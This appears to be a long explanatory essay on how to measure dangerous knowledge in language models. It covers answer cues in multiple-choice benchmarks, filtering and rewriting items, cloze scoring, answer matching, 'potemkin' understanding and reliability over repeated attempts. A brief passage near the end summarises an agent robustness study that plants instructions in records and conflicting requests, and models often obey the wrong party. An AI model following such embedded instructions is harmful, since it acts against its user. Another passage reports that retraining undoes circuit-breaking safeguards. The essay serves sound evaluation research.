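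Using several models as filters should help, and Ovcharov recommends taking them from different vendors. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter rule to QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension. They hid the passages and dropped every question that at least two of three models still answered correctly, which removed half of the 3,972 questions. Without the passages, a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, still scored 33% on the remaining questions, compared with 25% for chance. This gap is small, but Qwen3-8B is a small model and a larger one might score higher.

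Filtering can also distort scores in the other direction. Haiku's filter disproportionately keeps items on which Haiku favors a wrong option. This is why Haiku scored below chance without the question, and it also affected the ordinary test. With the question included, Haiku scored 57.5% on a sample of the items the filter kept and 80.5% on a sample of those it rejected. Some of that gap must come from the loss of cues, and some probably from the loss of easier items. A developer that filters a hazard benchmark with its own model and then reports that model's lower score may make the model look less knowledgeable than it is.

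The remaining cues may not matter much for the strongest models. GPT-5.6 scored 95.8% on a sample of the filtered items when it saw the question. After correcting for guessing, the share of items it knows is 94% if its guesses are random and 91% if it guesses correctly 51.5% of the time. It clearly knows a great deal of Ukrainian law, and that knowledge may be how it recognised the correct options without seeing the question. Cues this strong would matter more for a model with a mid-range score.

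### Deleting a cue or deleting the items that carry it

Testers can also keep every item and remove the cue from each one. Ovcharov compares the exam results with a study by Watson and colleagues of 33,158 UK employment tribunal claims, which tested whether models can predict judgments or merely read wording that gives away the outcome. Watson and colleagues deleted that wording but kept every case. Performance hardly fell, so the models had evidently been using something else in the text.

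Removing a cue from every item prevents any model from using it. Deleting the items that contain the cue requires a detector, and any item the detector misses stays in the benchmark with its cue. Deleting items also changes what the benchmark covers, because the deleted items may be easier or come from particular topics. In the Ukrainian exam, the filter kept 74.3% of the items on administrative law but only 63.2% of those on criminal law.

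A tester can only delete a cue they know about. The correct answer's position is easy to fix, and its length is manageable. If the wrong options are implausible, the tester has to write new ones.

The style of the options can also prevent the problem. Ovcharov ran the choices-only test on 1,655 four-option items from LEXam, a set of Swiss university law exams. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8%, slightly below chance, compared with 80.8% and 64.2% when they also saw the question. Every option in these items is a reference, such as "i and iii", to numbered statements in the question. The longest option has 33 characters, and none contains any legal content.

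This result is less reassuring than it seems. LEXam's format removes cues from the options, but cues may remain in the numbered statements, which the choices-only test hides along with the rest of the question. Suppose a baking item describes a failed loaf and lists "i. Yeast feeds on salt" and "ii. Yeast gives off carbon dioxide" among the possible explanations. A model may reject statement i without reading about the loaf, but the choices-only test can't reveal this because the options are only "i" and "ii". A tester would have to hide the description and leave the statements visible.

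### Rewriting the wrong options

If distractors can be ruled out because they sound false, one fix is to replace them with true statements that answer other questions. Ovcharov took distractors from the correct answers to other items in the same branch of law, matched for type and length. In a test on 197 items, this lowered Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 38.6% to 16.8% when the question was withheld, but only from 79.2% to 74.6% when it was shown.

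A score of 16.8% is below the 25% expected by chance, so the options still carry information about the answer. Ovcharov explains that the three distractors chosen for their similarity to the question also resembled one another, which left the correct answer as the odd one out. A model that favours options that resemble the others will tend to avoid the correct one. Choosing replacements for their similarity to the correct answer didn't solve the problem, and Ovcharov found no rule that brought accuracy to 25%.

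A test-taker could exploit the rewritten set by reversing the pattern, but Ovcharov overstates this somewhat in considering the set as exploitable as the original. A test-taker who rules out Sonnet's choice and guesses among the other three options will be right 27.7% of the time, (1 − 0.168)/3, which is barely better than chance. One who deliberately looks for the odd one out could do better, but the study didn't measure by how much.

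A language model used to write distractors may recognise its own writing when it is tested, which is a different risk. When Sonnet 4.6 wrote new distractors for 113 items, it answered 38.1% correctly without seeing the question, compared with 27.4% on the human-written versions. The sample is too small to establish that Sonnet recognises its own writing, but testers can easily avoid the risk by using a model from a family they don't plan to evaluate. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* recommends that the same person or model write all the options of an item, including the correct one, so that style doesn't give away the answer.

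### Detecting flawed items with BenchMarker

Rewriting can also introduce mistakes. Balepur and colleagues used BenchMarker to count some of them in MMLU-Pro, a revision of MMLU in which language models supplied extra distractors. Ten models averaged 79% accuracy on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro, but the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. One item asks how an element's atomic number changes, and its answer is "zero". A new distractor reads "does not change", which is also correct, so a model that picks it is wrongly marked down.

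Asking models to correct the flaws didn't work well either. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and a Qwen model received TruthfulQA items and the errors BenchMarker had found in them. The share of items with at least two errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but the models added a new kind of error to more than half of them.

BenchMarker checks questions for shortcuts, contamination and writing errors. It looks for shortcuts with the procedure described earlier, in which models answer without the question and then guess what the question was. An item is contaminated if it is available online, so BenchMarker searches the web for the question and answer, and GPT-5 judges whether the item appears in the results. It looks for writing errors by having language models check each question against 19 rules for exam writers, with a separate check for each rule.

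These judgments contain many errors. Balepur and colleagues compared them with 8,042 human labels, about half of which came from earlier research on student exams. For shortcuts, the important step is deciding whether the guessed question matches the original. GPT-5's published scores on this step imply that about a quarter of the mismatches it reported were false and it missed about a quarter of the real ones. For contamination, only 14% of its reports were false, but it missed around 44% of the items that people found online.

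Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single judge of writing errors in benchmarks, agreed with the human labels 82% of the time, while a judge that never reported an error would have agreed 74% of the time. On student exams, where errors are rarer, Gemini agreed 86% of the time, below the 93% that such a judge would have reached.

BenchMarker is therefore reasonable for comparing whole benchmarks but a poor basis for deleting an item without human review. Removing the items it flagged for shortcuts also left the ranking of ten models unchanged, which is reassuring for someone choosing the best model. But a safety decision depends more on how high a score is than on which model ranks first, and the scores could have changed even though the ranking did not.

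### Adding options and pairing questions

Evaluators can also make the format harder without looking for cues. Ivanov and Volkov (2025), in *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, tried this on WMDP's biology items, versions of MMLU, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one experiment, they added city names such as Kyoto and Lagos to the answer options of the biology items. Increasing the number of options from four to ten lowered scores by 9% to 13% of their original value, and increasing it to 26 lowered them by 11% to 17%.

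In another experiment, Ivanov and Volkov presented two questions together and required an answer to both. A model that answers 80% of single questions correctly would get both right only 64% of the time, even if pairing had no effect on it. On WMDP, they avoided this problem by calculating the change per question. Scores still fell, by between 1.2% (Mistral Large) and 31.6% (GPT-4o mini).

They also trained two models on paired chemistry questions to make the format familiar, then tested them again on the other benchmarks. The table gives the loss from pairing as a percentage of each model's original score. The study's charts conflict on some of these values, so the exact losses are uncertain.

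| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini after training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 31.6% | 23.7% | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| GPQA | 22.7% | 15.0% | 21.3% | 12.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.3% | 39.6% | 17.7% | 11.1% |

Most of this evidence suggests that the new formats are harder, rather than that they remove shortcuts. Neither change alters the original options, so a correct answer that was the longest of four is still longer than the distractors. Practice with pairs reduced the losses, which suggests that part of the difficulty was the unfamiliar layout. When Ivanov and Volkov instead listed every combination of answers as a single option, Mistral Large's loss on the same WMDP questions rose from 1.2% to 11.3%.

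Fewer lucky guesses can't explain the whole effect of adding city names as answer options. After correcting for guessing, a model that scores 80% with four options should score 76% with ten, a relative loss of 5%. The expected loss is even smaller if the model rules out the city names when it guesses. The observed losses were about twice as large. The study didn't run the choices-only test on the altered items, which would have shown directly whether cues had become less useful. All the models it tested are now old, and Ivanov and Volkov expected reasoning models to cope better.

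Eltahir and colleagues tried more carefully to separate the two explanations. They took several questions about the same passage or topic, merged all their options into one list, and had models assign an answer to each question. On QuALITY, the average accuracy of five open models fell from 75.8% to 59.6%. As a control, they kept the long list but replaced every wrong option with a correct answer from an unrelated group. Accuracy rose to 84.2%, so they concluded that the format itself does not lower accuracy and that the original drop came from having more plausible options to reject.

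The control doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it lengthens the list but also makes the distractors much easier, which could hide a moderate drop in accuracy caused by the format. Merging the lists also leaves cues in place. Between 82% and 97% of the models' choices came from the options originally written for the question, so the models could usually tell which options belonged together and then compare those.

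Removing the correct answer addresses the problem more directly, because it also removes that answer's cues. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) replaced one randomly chosen option with "None of the above" in most items of six benchmarks. When the replaced option is the correct one, a model that picks the longest remaining answer will be wrong. Across 18 open models, accuracy fell by about 12 points on average.

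Qwen2.5-7B lost 19.7 points, while a related model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 lost only 7.3. Elhady and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning coped better, but the reasoning model lost less mainly because it started 14 points lower. It finished at 53.4%, close to Qwen2.5-7B's 54.9%. Some of the drop may also come from reluctance to choose "None of the above", which human test-takers show even when it is the right answer.

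## Scoring answers without showing the options

Filtering and rewriting still let a model compare the correct answer with the alternatives, and it is hard to make those alternatives uninformative. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick correct answers from the options alone. On questions outside its training data, it was right 87% of the time on HellaSwag and 93% of the time on GoldenSwag, a subset that other researchers had selected to reduce HellaSwag's flaws.

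Testers can avoid the problem by hiding the options. In cloze scoring, they measure the probability the model assigns to each answer when the prompt doesn't include the others. In answer matching, the model writes its own answer and a second model compares it with the correct one.

### How cloze scoring works

The software gives the model a question followed by one candidate answer, and records the probability that the model assigns to each token of that answer. A token is a word or part of a word. For a question *q* and an answer *a* with *T* tokens, the score is the mean log probability per token:

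score(*a*) = (1/*T*) × [log p(*a*₁ | *q*) + log p(*a*₂ | *q*, *a*₁) + … + log p(*a*_T | *q*, *a*₁, …, *a*_T−1)]

The term p(*a*₂ | *q*, *a*₁) is the probability of the second token given the question and the first token. The software computes a score for every option and takes the highest-scoring one as the model's answer. Without the division by *T*, long answers would usually score lower, because each extra token adds a negative number to the total.

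Take the question "What can a cook add to the water to help a poached egg keep its shape?" The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Option | Probability of each word | Total log probability | Mean per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| White vinegar | 0.10, 0.90 | −2.41 | −1.20 |
| Salt and pepper | 0.02, 0.30, 0.90 | −5.22 | −1.74 |
| Baking soda | 0.02, 0.90 | −4.02 | −2.01 |
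| Olive oil | 0.01, 0.95 | −4.66 | −2.33 |

"White vinegar" has the highest mean, so the model gets the item right. It could not compare the options to find the longest one or the odd one out.

However, the score depends on how common the wording is as well as on whether the answer is true. Suppose the correct option were "Mild acid", with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.20. Its mean would be −3.11, the lowest of the four, and the model would get the item wrong with no change in its knowledge of eggs. "Salt and pepper" benefits from the same bias. After "salt and", the word "pepper" is almost certain, which raises the phrase's average above that of "baking soda", even though "baking soda" has the higher total.

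A tester can reduce this bias by subtracting the score each option gets without the question, so that a stock phrase doesn't score higher just because it is common. O'Brien and colleagues adjusted only for length when they applied cloze scoring to WMDP's biology items.

### Converting the WMDP items

Some items make no sense without their options. An option such as "Both A and C" is meaningless on its own, and a question like "Which of these cheeses melts best?" has no answer until the cheeses are listed. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find such items and excluded 197 of the 1,273 biology items, leaving 1,076.

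Scores on the converted items were much lower. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 72.43% on the full multiple-choice set to 46.28% on the cloze set, and Tulu-3 8B fell from 69.60% to 49.81%. Tulu therefore overtook Llama, which had been ahead on multiple choice even after the shortcut items were removed.

The removal of inflated marks does not explain the whole drop. Cloze scoring takes away cues, but it also takes away the chance to recognise a correct answer, penalises correct answers with unusual wording, and leaves the model no room to reason before answering. A low cloze score is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than it looks.

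### A safety comparison that changed with the format

The answer format affected which safeguard looked better in O'Brien and colleagues' study. They compared their filtered models with others that had learned the hazardous material and then undergone circuit breaking, further training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text on a chosen topic. One version added adversarial training, in which the model learns to withstand deliberate disturbances of that activity.

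The research group EleutherAI lists its models' scores in both formats on its page *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. A lower score means the model showed less of the unwanted knowledge, and random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Multiple choice (868 robust items) | Cloze (1,076 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, no safeguard | 42.97% | 36.34% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% |
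| Circuit breaking | 29.49% | 29.09% |
| Circuit breaking with adversarial training | 27.42% | 24.44% |

The multiple-choice scores differ by less than a point from those in the earlier audit of the same models.

A developer choosing between the strong filter and plain circuit breaking would prefer circuit breaking by about six points on multiple choice, but the filter by about five points on cloze. Both gaps are larger than chance would usually produce with this many items. The weak filter's 2.3-point advantage on cloze could be luck, but two other filtered models also did worse than plain circuit breaking on multiple choice and better on cloze.

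The reversal doesn't hold for the model with adversarial training, which had the lowest multiple-choice score in the table and tied with the strong-filter model on cloze.

When O'Brien and colleagues altered the models' internal activity to draw out correct answers, the filtered models improved on multiple choice but not on cloze. The researchers speculate that the models had learned general heuristics for answering multiple-choice questions. This could also explain the reversal. A filtered model lacks many of the facts but can still compare four options, whereas circuit breaking disrupts how a model handles the biology text itself, including the options.

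An open-book test supports this account. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. Filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract and nearly matched the unfiltered model with it. Models with circuit breaking did poorly even when given the abstract containing the answer. A low score in either format is therefore weak evidence of how a filtered model would perform if it could search for documents.

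Lack of practice with multiple choice probably doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores. O'Brien and colleagues further trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the robust items, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points.

Further training helps show which safeguard had removed the knowledge. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, with or without the adversarial component, but did not raise the filtered models' scores. Cloze scores, which ranked plain circuit breaking below the filters, were therefore a better guide to how long the safeguards would last. But the circuit-broken model with the adversarial component had also scored at chance on cloze, and its knowledge came back too. If users can download and retrain a model, a chance-level score in one format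 is poor evidence that the knowledge is gone.

### How answer matching works

Answer matching starts with a question and its correct answer, called the reference. The tester shows the model only the question. The model may reason first, then gives a final answer in its own words. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, the reference and the final answer, and decides whether the two answers match. The score is the share of questions on which the matcher finds a match.

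Chandak and colleagues instructed their matcher to accept an answer only if it covered everything in the reference answer. The answer could be more specific or use different words, and a number could differ by up to 1%. If the reference is "vinegar", then "a splash of white wine vinegar" matches and "something sour" does not.

The matcher only compares the response with a reference answer, so it doesn't need to be able to explain how to poach an egg. A model that judges the response without a reference has to be able to produce the correct answer itself. Chandak and colleagues tested both methods, along with several forms of multiple choice, in a study published in July 2025.

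They began with difficult problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark whose answers a program can check. For each problem, they compared the program's grade for a free-form answer from Qwen2.5-7B with each method's result. The table reports agreement as Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Method | Agreement with the program |
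|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging without a reference | 0.72 |
| The tested model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

The low figure for multiple choice comes mostly from problems that the model could not solve without the options but answered correctly when it saw them, which account for 85% of the disagreements. Judging each option separately produced an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. Yet the two methods often disagreed about which problems the model could solve, so a plausible total can hide many errors on individual problems.

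Cloze scoring did worst, probably because hard mathematics problems take several steps of working and the format allows none. It should be less of a problem for questions that only require recalling a fact, such as one about biology. The 0.07 is a reason to be wary of cloze scores on tasks that need reasoning, but it shouldn't be applied directly to WMDP.

Chandak and colleagues also used MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. No program can check most of these answers, so two of the researchers graded about 800 responses from four models for each benchmark, using web searches and calculators. The analysis included only questions that both graders considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single correct answer. This left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

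On both sets, recent models used as matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the second human did, and even Qwen3-4B came close. Models judging without a reference answer agreed less often, and multiple-choice scoring agreed least.

This comparison somewhat favours answer matching, because the human graders also used the reference answers. If a reference is wrong, the humans and the matcher will make the same mistake. The MATH results don't depend on human graders, though, and they support the same conclusion.

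### Changes in ranking and the cost of conversion

Answer matching also changed the models' rankings. Of the 17 models compared, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. WizardLM 2 and Llama-4 Scout dropped on GPQA-Diamond, while chat models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to rise. The choice of matcher had little effect on the rankings.

Without the answer options, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20% across models, and the best model reached about 60%. The models' ranking also changed between formats, which matters more than the ranking itself because these models are now old. A developer checking whether a new model knows more than its predecessor could reach a different conclusion with each format.

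Evaluating the 17 models with answer matching cost no more than using multiple choice, because the models wrote longer responses when they were given options. Finding suitable questions is a bigger obstacle than cost. Filtering for specific questions with one correct answer removed more than half of the items and shifted the mix towards subjects such as mathematics and physics.

This requirement is stricter than the one for cloze scoring, which only needs options that stand alone. "Lemon juice" is also a good answer to the poached egg question, but a matcher with "vinegar" as its reference would reject it. Some WMDP items ask for "a challenge" or "a primary reason" and may well have several good answers. Testers would have to drop these items, make them more specific or list the acceptable references.

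### Graders that reward form

Free answers introduce a new source of error because a person or a program has to grade them. When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged responses without a reference answer, more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong responses. Chandak and colleagues found that such judges often accepted a response without examining it closely.

Suppose the cook with the low-sugar jam asks two models where to store it. One explains the chemistry, gives a target acidity and recommends a year in the cupboard. The other tells her to use the fridge. The first response is wrong, but a grader who knows little about preserving could easily prefer it because it has the vocabulary and detail of expert advice. In a dangerous capability evaluation, a mistake like this makes a model look more hazardous than it is.

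Graders can also give inflated scores to answers that merely look harmful, so they should be instructed to judge both whether an answer attempts to help and whether it would work. O'Brien and colleagues gave their grader such instructions in a separate experiment on harmful requests.

A reference answer helps, but a matcher can still accept answers it shouldn't. A model could answer the egg question with "vinegar, lemon juice, salt or oil" and get credit for including the right ingredient without identifying which ones work. Chandak and colleagues did not test how well matchers resist vague or multiple answers. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice results, so that a model that excels only under answer matching looks suspicious.

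Extra detail causes a similar problem. "Add vinegar and boil the egg hard for twenty minutes" contains everything in the reference, and the matcher does not check the rest. That may be acceptable for a factual question, but one bad step can ruin a procedure. Longer answers, such as laboratory protocols, rarely have a single reference, so testers need a detailed marking scheme. If the answer is computer code, they can run it instead.

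Even when a model's answer is correct and graded fairly, it shows only that the model can state a fact when asked, not that it can apply it. A model may write "vinegar" when asked what helps a poached egg keep its shape, then fail to suggest it to a cook who says only that her eggs keep falling apart in the pan.

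## Testing whether a model can use what it states

Testers can check whether a model can use what it states by asking it to explain an idea and then giving it a task that depends on that idea. They can also change the details of a task, repeat it many times, or supply the facts it requires. These designs take more work than a list of questions, but they reveal more about whether a model can apply its knowledge.

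### Defining a concept and then using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could apply concepts they had defined correctly. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. When asked, it seemed to recognise that they didn't. The researchers call this kind of failure a potemkin, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

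Mancoridis and colleagues first explain why exams work for people. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels each example 1 (valid) or 0 (not valid). If *g* is the correct interpretation, a "keystone" is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with *g* on all of them must be *g*.

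This guarantee covers only the mistakes that people make. A model that misunderstands haikus in a way no person does could pass the exam and still make mistakes elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues say that human exams are valid for models if models and people can misunderstand concepts in the same ways. That condition is sufficient but stronger than necessary, because an exam also works if models have misunderstandings that people don't, as long as those misunderstandings always cause them to fail it. Only an experiment can show whether this happens.

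The researchers used each concept's definition as its keystone. The 32 concepts came from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, and included slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct.

The models then had to use the concepts in three kinds of task. In classification, they decided whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation, they produced an instance that met certain constraints, such as a game with a given number of players. In editing, they changed or completed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

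The potemkin rate counts only the concepts that a model defined correctly:

potemkin rate = use questions answered wrongly / all use questions on those concepts

Guessing gets half of the classification questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for that task. A classification rate of 1 therefore means the model did no better than chance. The rates for generation and editing are error rates without this adjustment.

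| Model | Classification (doubled) | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The overall classification figure of 0.55 means the models got about 27.5% of those questions wrong. They failed 40% of the generation and editing tasks. Each model attempted only about 32 generation tasks, so most of the differences between models in that column could be luck, although the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL is too large for that.

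### Objections to the potemkin test

A critic on the forum LessWrong objects, in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that people who understood the concept would not make, but examples don't show how often people would fail the same tasks. The objection weakens the claim that models misunderstand concepts in ways people can't. It matters less for a dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can use its knowledge, regardless of how people would perform.

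The critic also doubts the material on psychological biases. Behavioural scientists labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether a post shows a particular bias, so some of the models' errors may be disagreements with the label. The critic is less convincing about the doubling. The critic's post halves the rates for all three tasks to undo the doubling, but Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the classification rates, so the error rate for generation and editing is 40%.

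Stating a single definition may also be too easy a test of understanding. The researchers therefore simulated a harder test, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly. Passing it made the models only modestly more likely to succeed afterwards. But success meant answering all ten further questions correctly, which a model that is right 90% of the time would do only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so this measure makes fairly good performance look poor.

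In another test, of self-consistency, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted its earlier output 32% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time. GPT-4o's errors therefore don't all come from one stable but mistaken idea of each concept.

An automated version of the test doesn't need human labels. After a model answered an MMLU question correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers. It also graded answers it had deliberately written to be wrong, to check whether it approved everything. In 31% of cases, the grade didn't match whether the model had meant the answer to be correct. The study doubles this rate and reports it as 0.62.

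Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound because it misses mistakes that the model approves when checking its own work. It is a lower bound on errors of some kind, but not clearly on misunderstanding, because a badly worded question or a counting mistake also produces a disagreement. In one published example, Claude correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then rejected the answer. The o3-mini model scored 0.66 on this measure but rarely contradicted itself on the other, so the two probably measure different weaknesses.

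### Later studies of stating and acting

*CORE* (2025) found a similar gap with a different task. It asked models that had failed a mathematics exercise to describe the concept behind it, and they usually did so accurately. This shows that many failures aren't due to missing knowledge. It doesn't show how often a model that can describe a concept fails to use it, because the study looked only at exercises the models had failed.

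*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two OpenAI models on a market game in which sellers choose their locations, and compared what the models stated about the game with what they did in it. Based on the paper's percentages, GPT-4.1-mini stated the relevant knowledge correctly in 37 of 135 judgments and acted correctly in one. For GPT-5-mini, the counts were 36 and 20.

In one of the five conditions, GPT-5-mini scored 25.9% on both measures, which the study reports as a closed gap, but its table gives a gap of 14.8% there. That figure is consistent with counting the cases where the model stated the right idea and then acted wrongly. Equal averages can hide such cases, so a tester has to pair each statement with the matching action.

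*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) offers more evidence about why the gap arises. The study tested three small open models on stories about what people know and believe. In an invented example, a jar of jam has gone mouldy under its lid and a shopper picks it up. One question asks whether she knows about the mould, and another asks whether she will buy the jar or complain about it.

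On one benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about people's mental states, but only 28.9% of the questions about what they would do. Each question had two options, so guessing would have scored about 50%. A result so far below chance suggests a consistent mistake, perhaps predicting what people would do if they knew something they don't.

Accuracy on the behaviour questions rose to 63.2% when the prompt included a reminder of the person's mental state. Saxena and colleagues consider whether the model originally failed because it lacks the necessary reasoning ability or because it doesn't consistently apply knowledge it has. The improvement favours the second explanation for some of the errors, but accuracy was still only 13 points better than guessing. The researchers also note that a model may improve with help without having had all the knowledge beforehand,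 or fail to improve even though it has the ability.

A prompt that improves a model's accuracy on one task can also lower it on another. When the prompt included a solved example from a related story, Llama's accuracy rose to 66.0% on the behaviour questions but fell from 26.2% to 14.0% on judging whether people had acted reasonably.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. On that benchmark, it ranged from 21 to 72 points across the three models. On another, OpenToM, it was at most 8.5 points, and on DynToM, Qwen2.5-7B did 7.3 points better on the applied questions. A tester therefore can't take a typical gap from these studies and subtract it from a score on WMDP.

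There is less evidence about the strongest current models. *InvestPhilBench* (2026), which tests whether models can apply investors' methods, reports a gap in frontier models, though it takes a different form than in the pilot. The paper explains the gap with a 1983 theory of human learning, in which people turn facts into skills through practice, and argues that training on text can't supply that practice.

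This explanation is doubtful for recent models, which don't learn only by reading. In a central part of their training, which Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct solutions. That is a form of practice, at least in subjects where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming.

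### Changing the details but not the ability

A model may use a concept correctly in one task because the task resembles something in its training data. To check for this, testers change the wording, the surface details or the surrounding context while keeping the required ability the same. In the jam example, the cook could ask about plums instead of strawberries, mention that the recipe was her grandmother's, or put her question at the end of a long message about her kitchen. The model should still advise her to refrigerate low-sugar jam.

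A good set of variants also includes some where the answer changes, because a model that tells everyone to refrigerate their jam will pass all the tests above. In one such variant, the cook says that she used the full amount of sugar and sealed the jars properly, and the model should tell her that a cupboard is fine. *CORE* describes a model that reached the wrong conclusion on a mathematics problem because it followed its usual reasoning after the researchers swapped the numerator and denominator.

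Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, applied the same approach to agentic tasks, which a model carries out over many steps with software tools. They used 618 tasks in a simulated set of nine apps, such as changing the password of a payment account. The instruction and the correct result stayed the same, but the researchers added up to four complications:

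- a message in which someone other than the user asks for a different outcome
- text in a record that tells the reader to do something unrelated
- a request that involves an app outside the task
- an error message that leaves it unclear whether an action went through

With all the complications present, the average success rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 96.6% to 56.0%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 90.8% to 72.5%. Astra rose from fifth place to first, so the ordinary test predicted poorly which model would perform best with the complications.

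These drops show that success in a tidy environment overstates success in a messy one, but not that the models had lost the ability to use the apps. The message from another person did the most damage, and by itself reduced the models' successes by 42.2% on average. A model that changes the password to the one Michael suggested has used the app competently but followed the wrong person. The unclear error message, which is closer to a test of skill, reduced successes by 21.8%.

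A model that performs worse when given conflicting messages may still be useful to a malicious user, who can leave them out when setting up the task. A drop in performance from rewording the request is more relevant to evaluators, because the test's author can't predict how a user will phrase it.

Chance failures can also look like an effect of the variation. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time with either of two wordings. If a tester runs each wording once, the model will pass the original and fail the variant on 16% of items (0.8 × 0.2), and do the opposite on another 16%. The averages will be about equal, but someone who looks only at the items the model passed with the original wording will see a 20% failure rate on the variant and may blame the new wording. The potemkin rate has the same problem, since some of the errors it counts may come from a model that usually applies the concept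 correctly.

### How reliable a model is over repeated attempts

A model that succeeds on an item with probability *p* has these chances over *k* independent attempts:

at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

success every time = *p*ᵏ

With five attempts, the two measures are very different unless *p* is close to 0 or 100%:

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
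|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 0.03% |
| 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 59% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 95% |

A developer could accurately describe a model with a 60% success rate as almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail, depending on the measure.

The formulas apply to a single item, not to a benchmark's average. A score of 60% could mean that the model has a 60% chance of solving each item, or that it always solves 60 items out of 100 and never solves the rest. In the second case, both measures stay at 60% however many attempts the model makes. Real results usually fall in between. In Lia and Dipta's test, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 29.5% of the tasks with all the complications on an average attempt, and 44.0% at least once in four attempts. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, it would have solved 75% at least once.

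For the same reason, average accuracy can rise while the chance of at least one success falls, as Kim and colleagues point out. Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time. Its accuracy is 50%, and it has a 97% chance of solving each problem at least once in five attempts. If further training makes it solve one problem every time and the other only 20% of the time, accuracy rises to 60%, but the average chance of at least one success in five attempts falls to 84%.

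Kim and colleagues saw something similar in two small models trained with rewards on mathematics problems. The smaller model's accuracy on new problems rose from 62.6% to 74.8%, but the share it could solve given many attempts did not improve. Training made the models succeed more often on moderately difficult problems and sometimes eliminated rare successes on the hardest ones.

The chance of at least one success matters for harm when the user can easily try again and can recognise a good result, as in the earlier example of a program that works once in twenty attempts. The chance that every attempt succeeds matters more when a failure has serious consequences or the user can't check the output, as with the cook, who may not discover that the storage advice was wrong until the jam has spoiled.

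Users often fall between these cases because they can check a result, but not very well. Suppose a user tries answers until one seems right, always accepts a correct answer, and accepts a wrong one with probability *f*. The answer the user settles on will be correct with this probability:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If the model is right 5% of the time and the user never accepts a wrong answer, the user will eventually get a correct one. If the user accepts just 10% of wrong answers, the chance falls to 34%. A model with a low success rate can therefore be dangerous when an expert uses it, but much less so when a novice does.

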